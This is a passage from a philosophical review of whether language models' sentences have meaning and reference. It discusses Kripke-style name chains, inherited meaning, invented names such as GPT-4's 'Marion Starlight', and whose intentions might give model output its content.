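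Hattiangadi and Schoubye also worry that splitting words into pieces destroys information about meaning, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model put the pieces of the French word "contraire" back together, which activated features it also used for opposites in English and Chinese. When they took the features for "hot" from an English prompt and used them to replace the features for "small", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages.

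Hattiangadi and Schoubye also contrast a model with Sita, who is giving directions from Jackson Heights to New York University. She understands the names, remembers that the F train goes to a station near the university, and answers because of what she believes. They say nothing like this happens in a model. But when Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active before it produced "Austin". When researchers replaced these with features for California, it wrote "Sacramento". This looks something like recalling one fact to reach another, although the model also used a more direct association.

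These results have limits. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. Other models may plan less. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that the larger Qwen-3 models start the second line of a couplet with little planning, and that features for the approaching end of the line become active about halfway through. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that the coming rhyme can be read from the internal states of larger models at the line break, but a model may contain information without using it. Planning over a shorter distance seems to be common. To answer "an owl", a model has to write "an" before "owl", and *What's the plan?* (2026) finds signs in all 23 models it covers that the coming noun affects the choice of article.

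So a model represents "bat" in more than one way, and something in it probably does resemble Sita's reasoning. Their other reasons are weaker. The nerve cells that carry signals from the ear work much like those that carry signals from the eye, and none of them is marked as carrying speech. We also can't infer what a system intends from what its training rewarded. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but someone reading out a train timetable doesn't intend to reproduce.

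Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that two vectors for "bat" aren't yet two concepts. One might record only that "bat" sometimes occurs near "cave", and the other that it sometimes occurs near "cricket", without either being about anything. This reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument, because the claim that models can't tell the two words apart was supposed to show that they lack the right internal states. Without that claim, Hattiangadi and Schoubye have to show directly that a model's internal states aren't about animals or sports equipment.

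### Why the output would still seem meaningful

If chatbots' output is meaningless, we need to explain why it seems meaningful and is so useful. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's version of Putnam's ant example, the ant's trail happens to spell out the sentence about the bat. Sita will probably read it as a sentence even if she watched the ant make it, but if pressed, she will agree that it means nothing. They call the meaning she gives it "ersatz meaning", because she is in effect pretending that a competent speaker of English wrote it.

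They think we treat chatbots the same way, choosing whichever reading is likely to teach us most. If we ask whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot mentions bats, we take "bats" to mean the animals, since the answer would otherwise be absurd. On their view, this reading is useful but not correct, because there is nothing for it to be correct about. They rely on this practice themselves when they discuss Malik, citing ChatGPT for the average height of a five-year-old boy.

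In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) help explain why the pretence comes so easily. They suggest that fluent, responsive text gives readers the impression of a mind behind it, much as people see faces in clouds, and they call this "linguistic pareidolia". They add that such impressions aren't always mistaken, so we can't infer from the tendency whether a particular chatbot has a mind. Even if it doesn't, its sentences might still be meaningful.

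Pretending that an ant wrote English would teach us nothing about the window, whereas we often learn things from chatbots. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can explain the difference without giving up their view. A tree's rings carry reliable information about its age without meaning anything in a language, and a chatbot's output might carry information about Spain because of the text the chatbot was trained on. This explanation works well for true answers, but it is harder to apply to Guinzburg's complaint. Misleading tree rings don't state anything false, while ChatGPT apparently told her that it had read her essays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that this was false only within the pretence.

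### Denying that meaning needs an intention

Stone and Stojnić accept that the output is meaningful but argue that meaning doesn't require communicative intentions, even when people speak. In one of their cases, Dr X wants a nurse to give Mary her medication at six o'clock. His watch shows four, so he points at Room 9 and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But the watch stopped an hour ago, and Mary has swapped rooms with Jane. The nurse gives the medication to Jane at seven. Dr X intended something else, but the nurse can fairly say that she followed his instructions.

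In the other case, Dr X means to remind his child about a test at four o'clock but accidentally sends the message to the nurse, who tests a patient at four. She is wrong about what Dr X meant, but Stone and Stojnić think it would be bizarre to say that she only imagined that the message meant something.

These cases show that what a sentence says can differ from what the speaker intended. They don't show that a sentence can say something when nobody intended anything, because Dr X did intend to give an instruction and to write a reminder. A slip of the tongue is closer to such a case. Someone in a quiz who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats", has given a false answer and will lose the point, even though he never intended to use that word. He still intended to speak English and to answer the question, so the man who talks in his sleep may be a better example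 for Stone and Stojnić than any of their own.

Their explanation of slips comes from research on how people produce speech. A speaker who wants to mention a dog activates the entry for "dog" in her mental store of words, and some of the activation spreads to related entries, such as "cat" and "bone". Her brain selects the most active entry, then works out its grammar and sounds. Occasionally it selects the wrong entry, and she says "tennis bat" instead of "tennis racket". At a later stage the right sounds can come out in the wrong order, so that "big feet" becomes "fig beet". This process is fast and unconscious, and no single intention controls it.

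Stone and Stojnić conclude that the selected entry determines which word someone has used. The entry belongs to a particular word because of its history. The "racket" that people play tennis with goes back through French to Arabic, while the "racket" that means noise began in Middle English by imitating a sound. Once a speaker has produced a word, the conventions of the language give it its meaning, whatever she intended.

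This account also fits the example of Sita's bat. The entry for the animal led her to speak, so her statement was false, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye say. Their example therefore doesn't favour intentions over the selection of words.

Pronouns are harder, and to explain them Stone and Stojnić appeal to conventions about how sentences fit together. They borrow an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." The sensible reading is that Bush worships Thatcher, but people hear a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her", even after she explains that she meant Thatcher. When the second half of a sentence parallels the first, an object pronoun seems to refer back to the earlier object, even if the sentence then makes no sense.

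The example is good evidence that speakers can't make a pronoun refer to anyone they like, but it doesn't rule out a role for intentions. "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" means that Liz poked Stanley if the second half draws a parallel, and that she poked Phil if it describes her response to the tickling. Something has to settle which sentence the speaker produced, and her intention is an obvious candidate. Stone and Stojnić would presumably say that the process that produced the sentence settles this, as they do with words.

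The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that Sita's "bat" means the animal because the animal concept led her to say it, while Stone and Stojnić hold that it does because the entry for the animal word did. The main difference is that a concept has to be about bats, while an entry only needs the right history and effects. The evidence from later layers fits Stone and Stojnić's weaker requirement fairly well, since a model's different states for "bat" came from people's different uses of the word. Stone and Stojnić therefore have the better account of the chatbot's sentence.

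But the meaning they establish is derived. They compare a chatbot to a chess program, which makes real moves without intending to follow the rules. A move counts as castling because of rules that people made, and English speakers are likewise part of what makes the sentence about Madrid meaningful. The sentence's meaning is therefore no evidence that the model has any content of its own.

### Crediting chatbots with intentions

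Cappelen and Dever reject the remaining claim, that chatbots have no communicative intentions. They observe that people make sense of ChatGPT by treating it as something that knows, wants and asserts things, and they think this works too well for philosophers to dismiss. If existing theories of intention exclude chatbots, they would revise the theories, because they suspect that the supposed requirements for intention are just peculiarities of humans. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen and Dever never say what a communicative intention would be in a system like ChatGPT, or where exactly Grice went wrong.

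Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a more limited answer to what such an intention might be. He imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. The first kind believes one set of propositions, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets even where they conflict. He generated 10,000 short articles this way and trained a small network on them without labels for the type of author. From the network's state halfway through an article, he could tell which kind of author it was imitating 98% of the time. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the propositions it produced were ones that such an author would believe.

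Andreas concludes that a model can represent the intentions of a likely author, and that these representations can shape its text much as a writer's intentions shape hers. He denies that his network as a whole had communicative intentions, because its articles didn't express one coherent set of beliefs. That reason carries less weight for a chatbot trained to answer in one fairly consistent character. But a novelist can keep a character consistent without sharing the character's intentions, so consistency alone doesn't prove that the intentions are the chatbot's.

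Claude's planned rhymes don't prove a communicative intention either. Someone can plan to end a line with "rabbit" while making up verses that nobody will ever see, whereas a communicative intention also concerns what a reader will come to think. Stone and Stojnić report that researchers still disagree about whether chatbots keep track of people's beliefs at all or only exploit shallow cues in the text. Researchers could study this as Lindsey and colleagues studied the rhymes, by looking for a state that represents what the user already knows and changing that state. If the chatbot then explained more to a user it represented as ignorant, and stopped once it represented her as having understood, it would have at least part of what Grice required.

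## Can a model's sentences inherit meaning from its training text?

If the meaning of a chatbot's sentence about Madrid is derived, something must connect the sentence with the people who wrote about Madrid. Several philosophers explain this connection using Saul Kripke's account of names in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). His account explains fairly well how a model's words could refer to things. Sentences need more explanation, because a chatbot puts words together in ways that nobody has before, and a string of meaningful words isn't always a meaningful sentence.

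### How a name passes from one speaker to another

Kripke rejected the view that a name refers to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer, because those beliefs are often wrong or too vague. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), quotes Kripke's example of a man who hears about Richard Feynman in the marketplace. The man knows that Feynman is a famous physicist, but would have trouble telling him apart from Murray Gell-Mann, who was also one. He can still refer to Feynman. Feynman's parents named him and talked about him to friends, other people picked up the name, and it passed from speaker to speaker until it reached the man.

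A causal chain isn't enough by itself, so Kripke required that anyone who picks up a name intend to keep its reference. Suppose a man hears about Napoleon and decides to name his pet aardvark "Napoleon". The word reached him from people who were talking about the emperor, but he uses it to refer to the aardvark.

### The octopus and the logic student

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting patterns, and eventually it predicts the replies well enough to cut the cable and take one speaker's place. It can make sensible remarks about coconuts, but it has never been on land and couldn't connect the word "coconut" with an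 actual coconut, so Bender and Koller say it hasn't learned what the word means. They think the same is true of a model that learns only from form, meaning the shapes and order of words.

The man in the marketplace might not be able to pick Feynman out of a crowd either, but he can still talk about him. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) develop this reply in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, pointing out that Bender and Koller were mainly asking what a system can learn, not whether its words refer to anything.

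Their example is a student called Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano in a one-sentence article saying that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. In fact, Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The only thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel, but his text is still a false statement about Peano, not a true one about Gödel, because the name reached him through people who used it for Peano.

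Now suppose a model trained on the same article produces the same sentence. Neither the model nor Luke has had any contact with Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen say that the words in the article are forms "with particular histories of referential use", not bare shapes. The trail of Putnam's ant has no such history. The history of "Peano" settles whom Luke is talking about even if he doesn't know that history, and perhaps the same is true of the model.

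This dependence on other people is constitutive, as a variation on Putnam's Twin Earth shows. Suppose that people on another planet have written exactly the same texts as people here, but about their own Peano, a different man with the same name and career. Engineers there could train a network with exactly the same weights as ours. Its "Peano" would refer to their man and ours would refer to ours, so the word's reference consists partly in facts about the writers. But the same is true of Luke's word, and nobody concludes that Luke has no thoughts of his own. Borrowing a name's reference therefore doesn't settle whether the borrower has a mind.

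Mandelkern and Linzen think that whether a model's words refer depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers in the right way. They don't claim to have proved that models' words do refer, but they offer a thought experiment to show that isolation is no obstacle. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber, and his only contact with the world is through text on a screen, to which he can reply. In time he writes messages such as "Get me out of here!" and repeats Luke's claim about Peano. Most people would say that he is referring to Peano. The example is convincing about isolation, but Izzy also wants to get out, and we assume that he has a mind, so it doesn't show whether something without a mind could belong to the community too.

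### Can a model meet Kripke's condition?

Kripke's condition seems to exclude anything that has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the condition can require at most an implicit intention to use a word as others do, since small children use names successfully. They leave open whether models have even this implicit intention.

Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that their words refer anyway. He separates learning a name from using it later. People who already know the name "Obama" usually say it without thinking about how anyone else uses it, so he concludes that later uses require only that the speaker doesn't intend to use the name differently. A model without intentions meets this requirement. Learning the name takes more, because something has to ensure that the new user will carry on the old use. An intention does this in people, and Koch says that design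 does it in models, because engineers build them to use words as people use them in the training text. Kripke required the intention in order to exclude cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and decides to give it to a pet aardvark, and a model without intentions can't make such a decision.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls this strategy needlessly controversial. One of his objections is that people and models do very different things with words. A person can look at a beach ball and describe it as red, but a model without perception cannot. Koch answers in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that this doesn't matter, because on Kripke's account people can refer to things they couldn't recognise.

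In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler makes the more basic objection that training text isn't part of a chain of communication and only supplies data about which words tend to follow which. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in books by Kant and A. J. Ayer, where it makes no difference to the count that Kant and Ayer meant something. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence, and the comparison seems wrong. The number of "and"s would be much the same whatever Kant had written about, but what a model writes about Peano depends on what people wrote about him, which depends partly on what he did. If he had been a composer, the model would describe him as one.

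Wheeler agrees that the human origin of the text matters. In his view, an exact duplicate of ChatGPT that arose by accident would not state any truths. But he thinks human intentions enter through the model's designers rather than through a chain of speakers.

Other philosophers disagree about whether anything can replace the intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that deference can. According to Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Jessica Pepp drops the requirement of an intention altogether and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference. She would then need another explanation of the aardvark case. An obvious one is that the aardvark's owner gave the name a new bearer. On that account, a name keeps its reference unless someone breaks with the old use, even if some users don't intend to continue it.

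This explanation also works for chatbots. Anthropic named a model "Claude", although the training text already mentioned many other Claudes. When the chatbot writes "I am Claude", the name refers to the chatbot and not to Claude Monet, because people introduced a new use of the name and trained the model on it. The model can follow both uses without having intended to start either.

### From words to sentences

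Such a chain can give a name its reference, and Koch extends the idea to words for kinds of things. But a sentence nobody has written before has no chain of its own. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), try to explain how such a sentence could still get its meaning from the training text.

Lederman and Mahowald imagine a page from a biography of Shakespeare flying into a malfunctioning photocopier, which copies it by accident. The name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the playwright, and the sentences still mean what they meant in the book, although nobody intended to copy them. Lederman and Mahowald call this "derivative" meaning, and reserve "basic" meaning for words that come directly from an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions.

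A program that chose each word by looking at the previous thousand would just copy out its training text, like the photocopier. At the other extreme, a program could pick single words at random from the text and copy them. When it prints "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because it is a copy of a word that did. The program's output is nearly always gibberish, but very occasionally it will include "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald say that this string is meaningless as a whole, even though each of its words has a meaning. The way people combine words played no part in producing the string, just as it plays no part when wind blows sand into the shape of a sentence.

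Two-word and three-word models, which choose each word based on the previous one or two, do slightly better. They often reproduce short phrases, which may be meaningful. But when a two-word model produces "Shakespeare wrote plays", it chooses "plays" only because of "wrote", so it would have been just as likely to choose "plays" after "Beethoven wrote". Lederman and Mahowald therefore think the longer sentences these models produce probably don't mean anything as a whole.

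Lederman and Mahowald then describe a program that replaces each name in a sentence with another name at random. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might produce "Plato was born in 1564". They say this sentence is meaningful, even though it is false and perhaps no one had ever thought of it before. "Plato" gets its reference from people who wrote about Plato, and the rest of the sentence keeps the structure that a person gave it. The program has no more knowledge of Plato than the two-word model has of Beethoven. The difference is that the program preserves the structure of a sentence, while the two-word model has no such structure to preserve.

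A language model usually doesn't start from one human sentence and change a word, so it must preserve something more general. Grammar isn't enough, because a program that replaced words with others of the same grammatical type could produce "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald suggest intelligibility instead. A string of words is intelligible in English if someone could understand a use of it in line with the conventions of English. They propose that a model's new sentences are meaningful if its output is causally sensitive to the intelligibility of its training text, and they give a rough test for this:

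- If the training text were intelligible, would the model reliably produce intelligible text?
- If the training text were not intelligible, would the model reliably produce text that was not intelligible either?

Language models seem to pass the test, since nearly everything they write is intelligible and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. The program that picks single words fails because it produces gibberish whatever its training text is like.

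False statements don't count against a model in this test, because a false sentence such as "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is still intelligible. It also doesn't matter that software cuts the text into pieces before training. A photocopier responds only to marks on paper, but it still copies words, because it reliably produces words when there are words on the page. A model that reliably reassembles the pieces into words also copies words.

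Lederman and Mahowald say that passing the test is neither necessary nor sufficient for the right kind of causal sensitivity. Even a model with that sensitivity might have no meaning to inherit. Suppose the wind happened to blow the sand of a desert into millions of English sentences, and engineers trained a model on photographs of them. The sentences would be intelligible because people could understand other uses of the same strings, and the model's output would be intelligible too. But nobody would have meant anything by the words in the sand. So for a new sentence to inherit meaning, its words must come from words that already had a meaning, and the model's way of combining them must depend on how people combine words.

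A language model doesn't copy each word from a single original, as a photocopier does, but this doesn't seem to be a serious problem for the idea that its words inherit meaning. Each of the many uses of "Shakespeare" in the training text changed the values in the network slightly, so no single use is the original of the "Shakespeare" on the user's screen. Similarly, most people couldn't say where they first heard the name, and they have adjusted their use of it many times since. The man in the marketplace can refer to Feynman even if he has forgotten who told him about Feynman.

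### Consumers of names

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without asking whether a model has a mind. He argues that we should assess a chatbot's output with theories of language, because the output is language. Philosophers often test models against theories of mental content instead, and he thinks models trained only to predict text fail those tests.

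The British philosopher Gareth Evans held in 1982 that each name belongs to a practice in which a community stores information about the name's bearer. Producers have met the bearer and can add to this information, while consumers only draw on what others have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and we still use it to talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use. They have clearly stored a great deal of the relevant information. In "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS", for example, a model can identify a person, a place and an organisation, and some models did well on tasks like this without special training.

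Evans thought that a speaker must also intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because two people can have the same name. Grindrod drops this requirement and mentions Eliot Michaelson's proposal that later events can settle which person or thing a word referred to. For example, if a chatbot mentions Springfield and then discusses the governor of Illinois, we can tell which Springfield it was. The proposal is less helpful if the conversation ends after one sentence.

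The other theory Grindrod uses is Millikan's. She thinks words survive because they do something useful for both speakers and hearers, and that a particular use of a word gets its function from this history, whatever the speaker has in mind. For instance, people keep making statements because statements often enough give their hearers true beliefs. An ant that traces a word in the sand doesn't continue this history, but Grindrod argues that a language model does, because training makes it sensitive to the reasons people had for using each word where they did. He thinks a two-word model captures too little of people's usage to continue the history. But the two-word model would have no "Madrid" to reproduce if people hadn't found the word useful, so its single words seem to have the right history too. Lederman and Mahowald treat these simple models better, since they accept that the models'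 words are meaningful and deny only that their sentences are.

Grindrod describes language models as parasitic on human speakers, but he adds that all consumers are, including a schoolgirl writing about Aristotle. Unlike a text-only model, she is also a producer of some names, such as her brother's. Pepp similarly argues in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?* that human utterances get meaning both from the language and from what speakers believe and intend, while a model's output gets its meaning only from the language. On both views, the model's output has real meaning, but people have a further source of meaning that the model lacks.

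### A model trained on another model

Engineers often train one model on text that another model produced. Suppose that model A learns from human writing, model B learns only from A's output, and so on to model Z. Inherited meaning should survive all these steps. Kripke's account sets no limit on the length of a chain. Lederman and Mahowald say that the word "Shakespeare" on the thirteenth page of the 423rd copy of a biography's third printing refers to the poet, because the copying leads back to the author. B's words likewise lead back to human authors through A. Koch's requirement also holds at every step, as long as engineers build each model to use words as its training text does. And if A's sentences are intelligible, B can be sensitive to that, just as A was sensitive to the intelligibility of human writing.

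The meaning would still be derived when it reached Z. If the same series of models existed on Twin Earth, Z's "Peano" would refer to the other Peano, even though no human writing had gone directly into Z. Adding steps doesn't make the meaning any more Z's own. It doesn't weaken the meaning either, just as a legible photocopy of a photocopy means the same as the original.

Mistakes alone don't break the chain. If A writes that Peano was a Venetian composer and B repeats it, B's sentence is false, but it is still about Peano, as Luke's was. But if each model lost some of the patterns in its training text, rare names might disappear and the sentences might eventually become gibberish. A later model trained on that gibberish could still copy meaningful words, but it would have no meaningful sentences to learn from.

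A mistake along the chain can also change what a name refers to. In Evans's best-known example, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island, and it is now the island's name. Something similar could happen if A confused two chemists called Anna Keller and wrote hundreds of pages about a single career that combined theirs. B's use of the name would then trace back to both women. In his early work, Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. If neither chemist is the dominant source, there may be no fact as to which of them B's sentences are about.

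Koch notes that engineers could train a system to depart from human usage, and might also do so by accident. Suppose they reward B only for correct answers to sums, and B happens to get more of them right when it writes "Tuesday" in place of "seven" in its working. Training will strengthen this substitution, although nobody chose it. "Tuesday" in B's working would no longer mean the day. If it meant seven, it wouldn't have inherited that meaning from how people used the word.

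The chain has to start with words that mean something. Grindrod imagines a model trained on an elaborate artificial language whose expressions don't refer to anything. The model might predict the next symbol very well, but neither it nor any model trained on its output would have any reference to inherit. Names that a model invents raise a related problem, because the model can't have inherited their reference from anyone. If a second model learns such a name from the first, its use can refer to the thing named only if the first model's did.

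## Whose intentions could give a model's output its content?

When a model makes up a name, the name can't get its reference from the training text, because no one who wrote that text used it for the same thing. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to pick a historical person, invent an unrelated name, and give facts about the person under that name without revealing the real one. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", an eighteenth-century figure who wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, grew increasingly paranoid, worked with the Committee of Public Safety during the Reign of Terror, and died in the reaction that ended it. Readers who know the period will think of Maximilien Robespierre. Even if a character in some forgotten novel is called Marion Starlight, that wouldn't explain how the name came to refer to Robespierre here.

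Their second example is a model that draws a picture out of typed characters, names its parts, and describes the picture using those names. Suppose it draws a harbour with a crooked lighthouse that it calls "Old Bertram". Writers had mentioned Robespierre before the model did, but this lighthouse didn't exist until the model drew it.

When people introduce a name, their intentions usually connect it with its bearer. Parents, for example, intend to name this baby and not the one in the next cot. If models have no intentions, either somebody else's intentions or something other than an intention must connect a name that a model introduces with its bearer.

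### Writers and raters

The people who wrote the training text can account for the content of most of what GPT-4 wrote about Marion Starlight. Green explains this with J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Someone who knows only that "mbwa" is a Swahili noun and "anabweka" a verb can say "Mbwa anabweka", and the sentence will still mean that the dog barks. Green thinks that language models do at least this much, so their words have their usual meanings. But "Marion Starlight" has no usual meaning. Its grammar shows that it is a name, but not whose name it is. Stone and Stojnić's explanation of word meaning has the same gap, since it relies on a word's history and a new name has none.

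Raters never saw the name either, though they may have rewarded a general habit, such as using an invented name for the same person throughout an answer. Lederman and Mahowald report that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière consider human feedback critical to the meaning of a model's text, because it aligns the model with human goals. Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this feedback also produce text that seems meaningful, and they expect that such a model could play the guessing game well enough that the case for saying its names refer would be just as strong. This seems right about most of the text, since feedback can improve text that already has meaning, as a teacher's marks may improve a pupil's essays.

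### Designers

Designers can give content to an output they never imagined. A very precise thermometer may show a temperature that nobody has thought about, and the number still stands for that temperature because the maker intended every reading to work that way. Similarly, suppose an observatory's software names each comet its telescope discovers with a code. The code for a comet that no person has seen refers to that comet because astronomers set up the naming rule.

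In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler describes sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel. Their bank sends offers addressed to "SAMUEL", and nobody at the bank has either man in mind when it sends them. But Wheeler meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, and the bank's staff and programmers intended the system to use customers' names in this way. So each offer is for one particular Samuel.

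Wheeler thinks that ChatGPT's sentences are true or false because of its designers' intentions. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees can be right without having any intentions, because people designed it to give true readings. Engineers likewise designed ChatGPT to give true and relevant answers, and they largely succeeded. Wheeler also suggests that ChatGPT uses names rather like descriptions. If so, "Marion Starlight" could stand for whoever fits the accompanying description, even though nobody had used the name before.

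Stone and Stojnić accept this sort of explanation for older programs. A weather-report generator turns figures from a simulation into sentences by steps its engineers chose, so the engineers settled what "light rain" would report. They didn't need to meet the readers to do this, just as the owner of a billboard can tell passing drivers "Jesus loves you" without having met them. But a chatbot generally has no set of data to put into words, and no engineer decided which expressions would report which facts. OpenAI's engineers wrote no rule connecting invented names with people, as the observatory's programmers did for codes and comets.

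A sentence about Marion Starlight can be true only if something has already settled who that is. Wanting the sentence to be true doesn't settle it, just as an editor who tells her reporters to print only true stories doesn't settle whom the stories are about. So if Wheeler said that it is enough for the engineers to have wanted true answers, that would not explain whom the model's sentence is about.

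Lederman and Mahowald have a different objection. Suppose that Team A builds a model to measure how probable sentences are for another program, and Team B builds the same model as a chatbot. Given the guessing-game prompt, both models write the same text. Lederman and Mahowald find it odd to say that only the name invented by Team B's model refers to anyone. This objection is less convincing, because purposes sometimes make such a difference, as they did for the vending machine in Panama.

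### Companies that speak through machines

Perhaps the intentions that matter are those of the company that deploys a chatbot. In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) developed this idea for earlier text-generating systems. Nickel relies on the distinction between an utterance's content and its force. "The prince is wearing a wig" and "Is the prince wearing a wig?" have the same content, but a speaker uses the first to assert it and the second to ask whether it is true. Nickel thinks a machine can supply the content while a person or company supplies the force.

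To show that machines can supply content, Nickel compares a thermometer with Google's route directions. The thermometer's designer can predict its reading from the temperature alone. But probably no one without a computer could quickly produce directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, which in 2013 included a roundabout at step 110. No engineer had those directions in mind, and perhaps nobody had ever considered them. Nickel concludes that their content comes from the system, though he adds that people had already put a good deal of intelligence into the map and the roads.

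The system still can't take responsibility for the directions, so Nickel treats it as a proxy. If Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour, she may choose the brand, but anyone who wants to know why she bought whole wheat should ask Bart. Similarly, a company is responsible for what its ticket-selling program tells customers. Nickel foresaw that a company might try to disown an agreement because its program had used old prices. Air Canada later tried something similar with its chatbot and lost.

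Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, think Nickel leaves it unclear whether machines perform speech acts, such as asserting and promising. Nickel says machines meet the conditions to some degree, but nobody can partly promise something. Green and Michel start from a less demanding act, which they call verbal signalling. A machine signals verbally if its makers designed it to convey the information in its sentences. A speech act also commits somebody to something.

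A commitment can cover cases nobody has considered. If a state taxes income at 6 percent, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from a woman who earned $50,000, even if no official has heard of her. When a tax collector writes to her, he makes the demand on the state's behalf. Green and Michel argue that he doesn't need the elaborate communicative intention Grice described, as long as his demand stays within the state's commitment.

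They then compare two machines that might act for a government. The first, Traffic I, photographs a speeding car and posts the driver a letter demanding 50 euros. They say it signals verbally but doubt that it asserts anything, because it has goals but no mental representations. The second, RobotCop, patrols the motorway, predicts accidents, questions drivers, and decides whether to give a warning or a fine of up to 20 euros. They think the best explanation of its behaviour would credit it with beliefs and objectives, and that it could therefore assert things and warn people on behalf of the police. An objective, in their sense, doesn't require consciousness or much confidence of success. RobotCop is imaginary, and they claim only that such a machine is technologically possible.

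Proxy speech explains who is responsible for a statement better than it explains what the statement is about. A newspaper may have to pay for a libel even though its editor never knew whom the reporter meant. OpenAI might likewise have to answer for what its model wrote about Marion Starlight, but its policies don't imply that this is Robespierre in the way that the tax rate implies what the woman owes. On Nickel's account the content comes from the system, which leaves open how the system's new name got its reference. If Green and Michel answer that the system has objectives, the name may get its reference from the model's own aims rather than the company's.

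Researchers also disagree about whether companies can take over all the responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that naming an owner leaves a gap in responsibility, because commitments and entitlements in conversation hold between particular speakers. Sparrow and colleagues (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, hold that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only if people accept responsibility for them. They also warn against holding people responsible for claims they never asserted.

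### The person who wrote the prompt

The user in the guessing game asked for an invented name, so she may intend whatever name comes back to refer to the person the text best describes. Similarly, a host might announce that the next guest through the door will be "the Duke" for the evening. His intention gives the name its reference even though he doesn't know who the guest will be. This account explains GPT-4's actual answer fairly well.

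Lederman and Mahowald test it by imagining a program that feeds random strings of words to a model. One string happens to match the guessing-game prompt, and the model writes about Marion Starlight as before. They think the name would still refer to Robespierre, although this time no user intended anything.

Such a coincidence would be extraordinary, so some people may not trust their judgment about it. But users often get names they didn't ask for. If a user asks only for a drawing of a harbour, and the model adds that "Old Bertram has seen better days", she had no intention about that name when she wrote the prompt. She may work out that Old Bertram is the lighthouse, but she is then a reader finding out what the name refers to.

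### Readers

Lederman and Mahowald consider readers the most promising option for anyone who thinks that new names refer but that models have no intentions. They have in mind a theory from Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). Cappelen and Dever are externalists, who think content depends on things outside the speaker's head, such as the history of a name. But they think externalists have built their theories too closely around humans. They propose "anthropocentric abstraction", taking a theory that works for people and removing the parts that reflect only how people happen to do things. In Kripke's theory, for example, a name's history begins when somebody gives the name to a thing, perhaps while pointing at it. The more general version requires only that something anchor the word to the thing.

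Their main example is SmartCredit, a program that sorts loan applicants and labels some of them "high risk". Its training anchors this label to borrowers who are high risk. The label can keep this meaning even if some borrowers in the training set are mislabeled, just as a child who once hears someone call a fox a dog can still learn what "dog" means. The content also depends on the system's surroundings and use. If an identical network were trained on hospital records and doctors used it to sort patients, its output would be about illness, not loans.

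There are many ways to make a theory more general, so Cappelen and Dever need a way to choose between them. They adapt the philosopher Timothy Williamson's suggestion that we should interpret people in the way that credits them with the most knowledge. For a machine, they think the right theory of content is the one that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. A reader can therefore be wrong about what the machine's output means. If she takes "Marion Starlight" to refer to Napoleon, she will come to believe, falsely, that Napoleon died in the 1790s, but if she takes the name to refer to Robespierre, she can learn something about him.

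This also explains why a sentence the wind happens to leave in the sand means nothing, even if it looks exactly like one a visitor wrote. Cappelen and Dever can say that the wind's marks are too random to give anyone knowledge, whereas a theory on which marks mean whatever readers take them to mean would treat both sentences alike.

Lederman and Mahowald reply with an imagined species of frog that evolves to croak only on nights before rain, and whose croak happens to sound like the English word "rain". English speakers who hear the croak as that word will learn that rain is coming. The croak still isn't an English word, but Cappelen and Dever's theory seems to imply that it means rain.

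A defender could add that the sounds must come from people's use of the language, as a language model's words do. This would exclude the frog's croak, but it would make readers only part of the explanation. Writers would give the ordinary words their meanings, and what readers can learn would help settle what the new name means.

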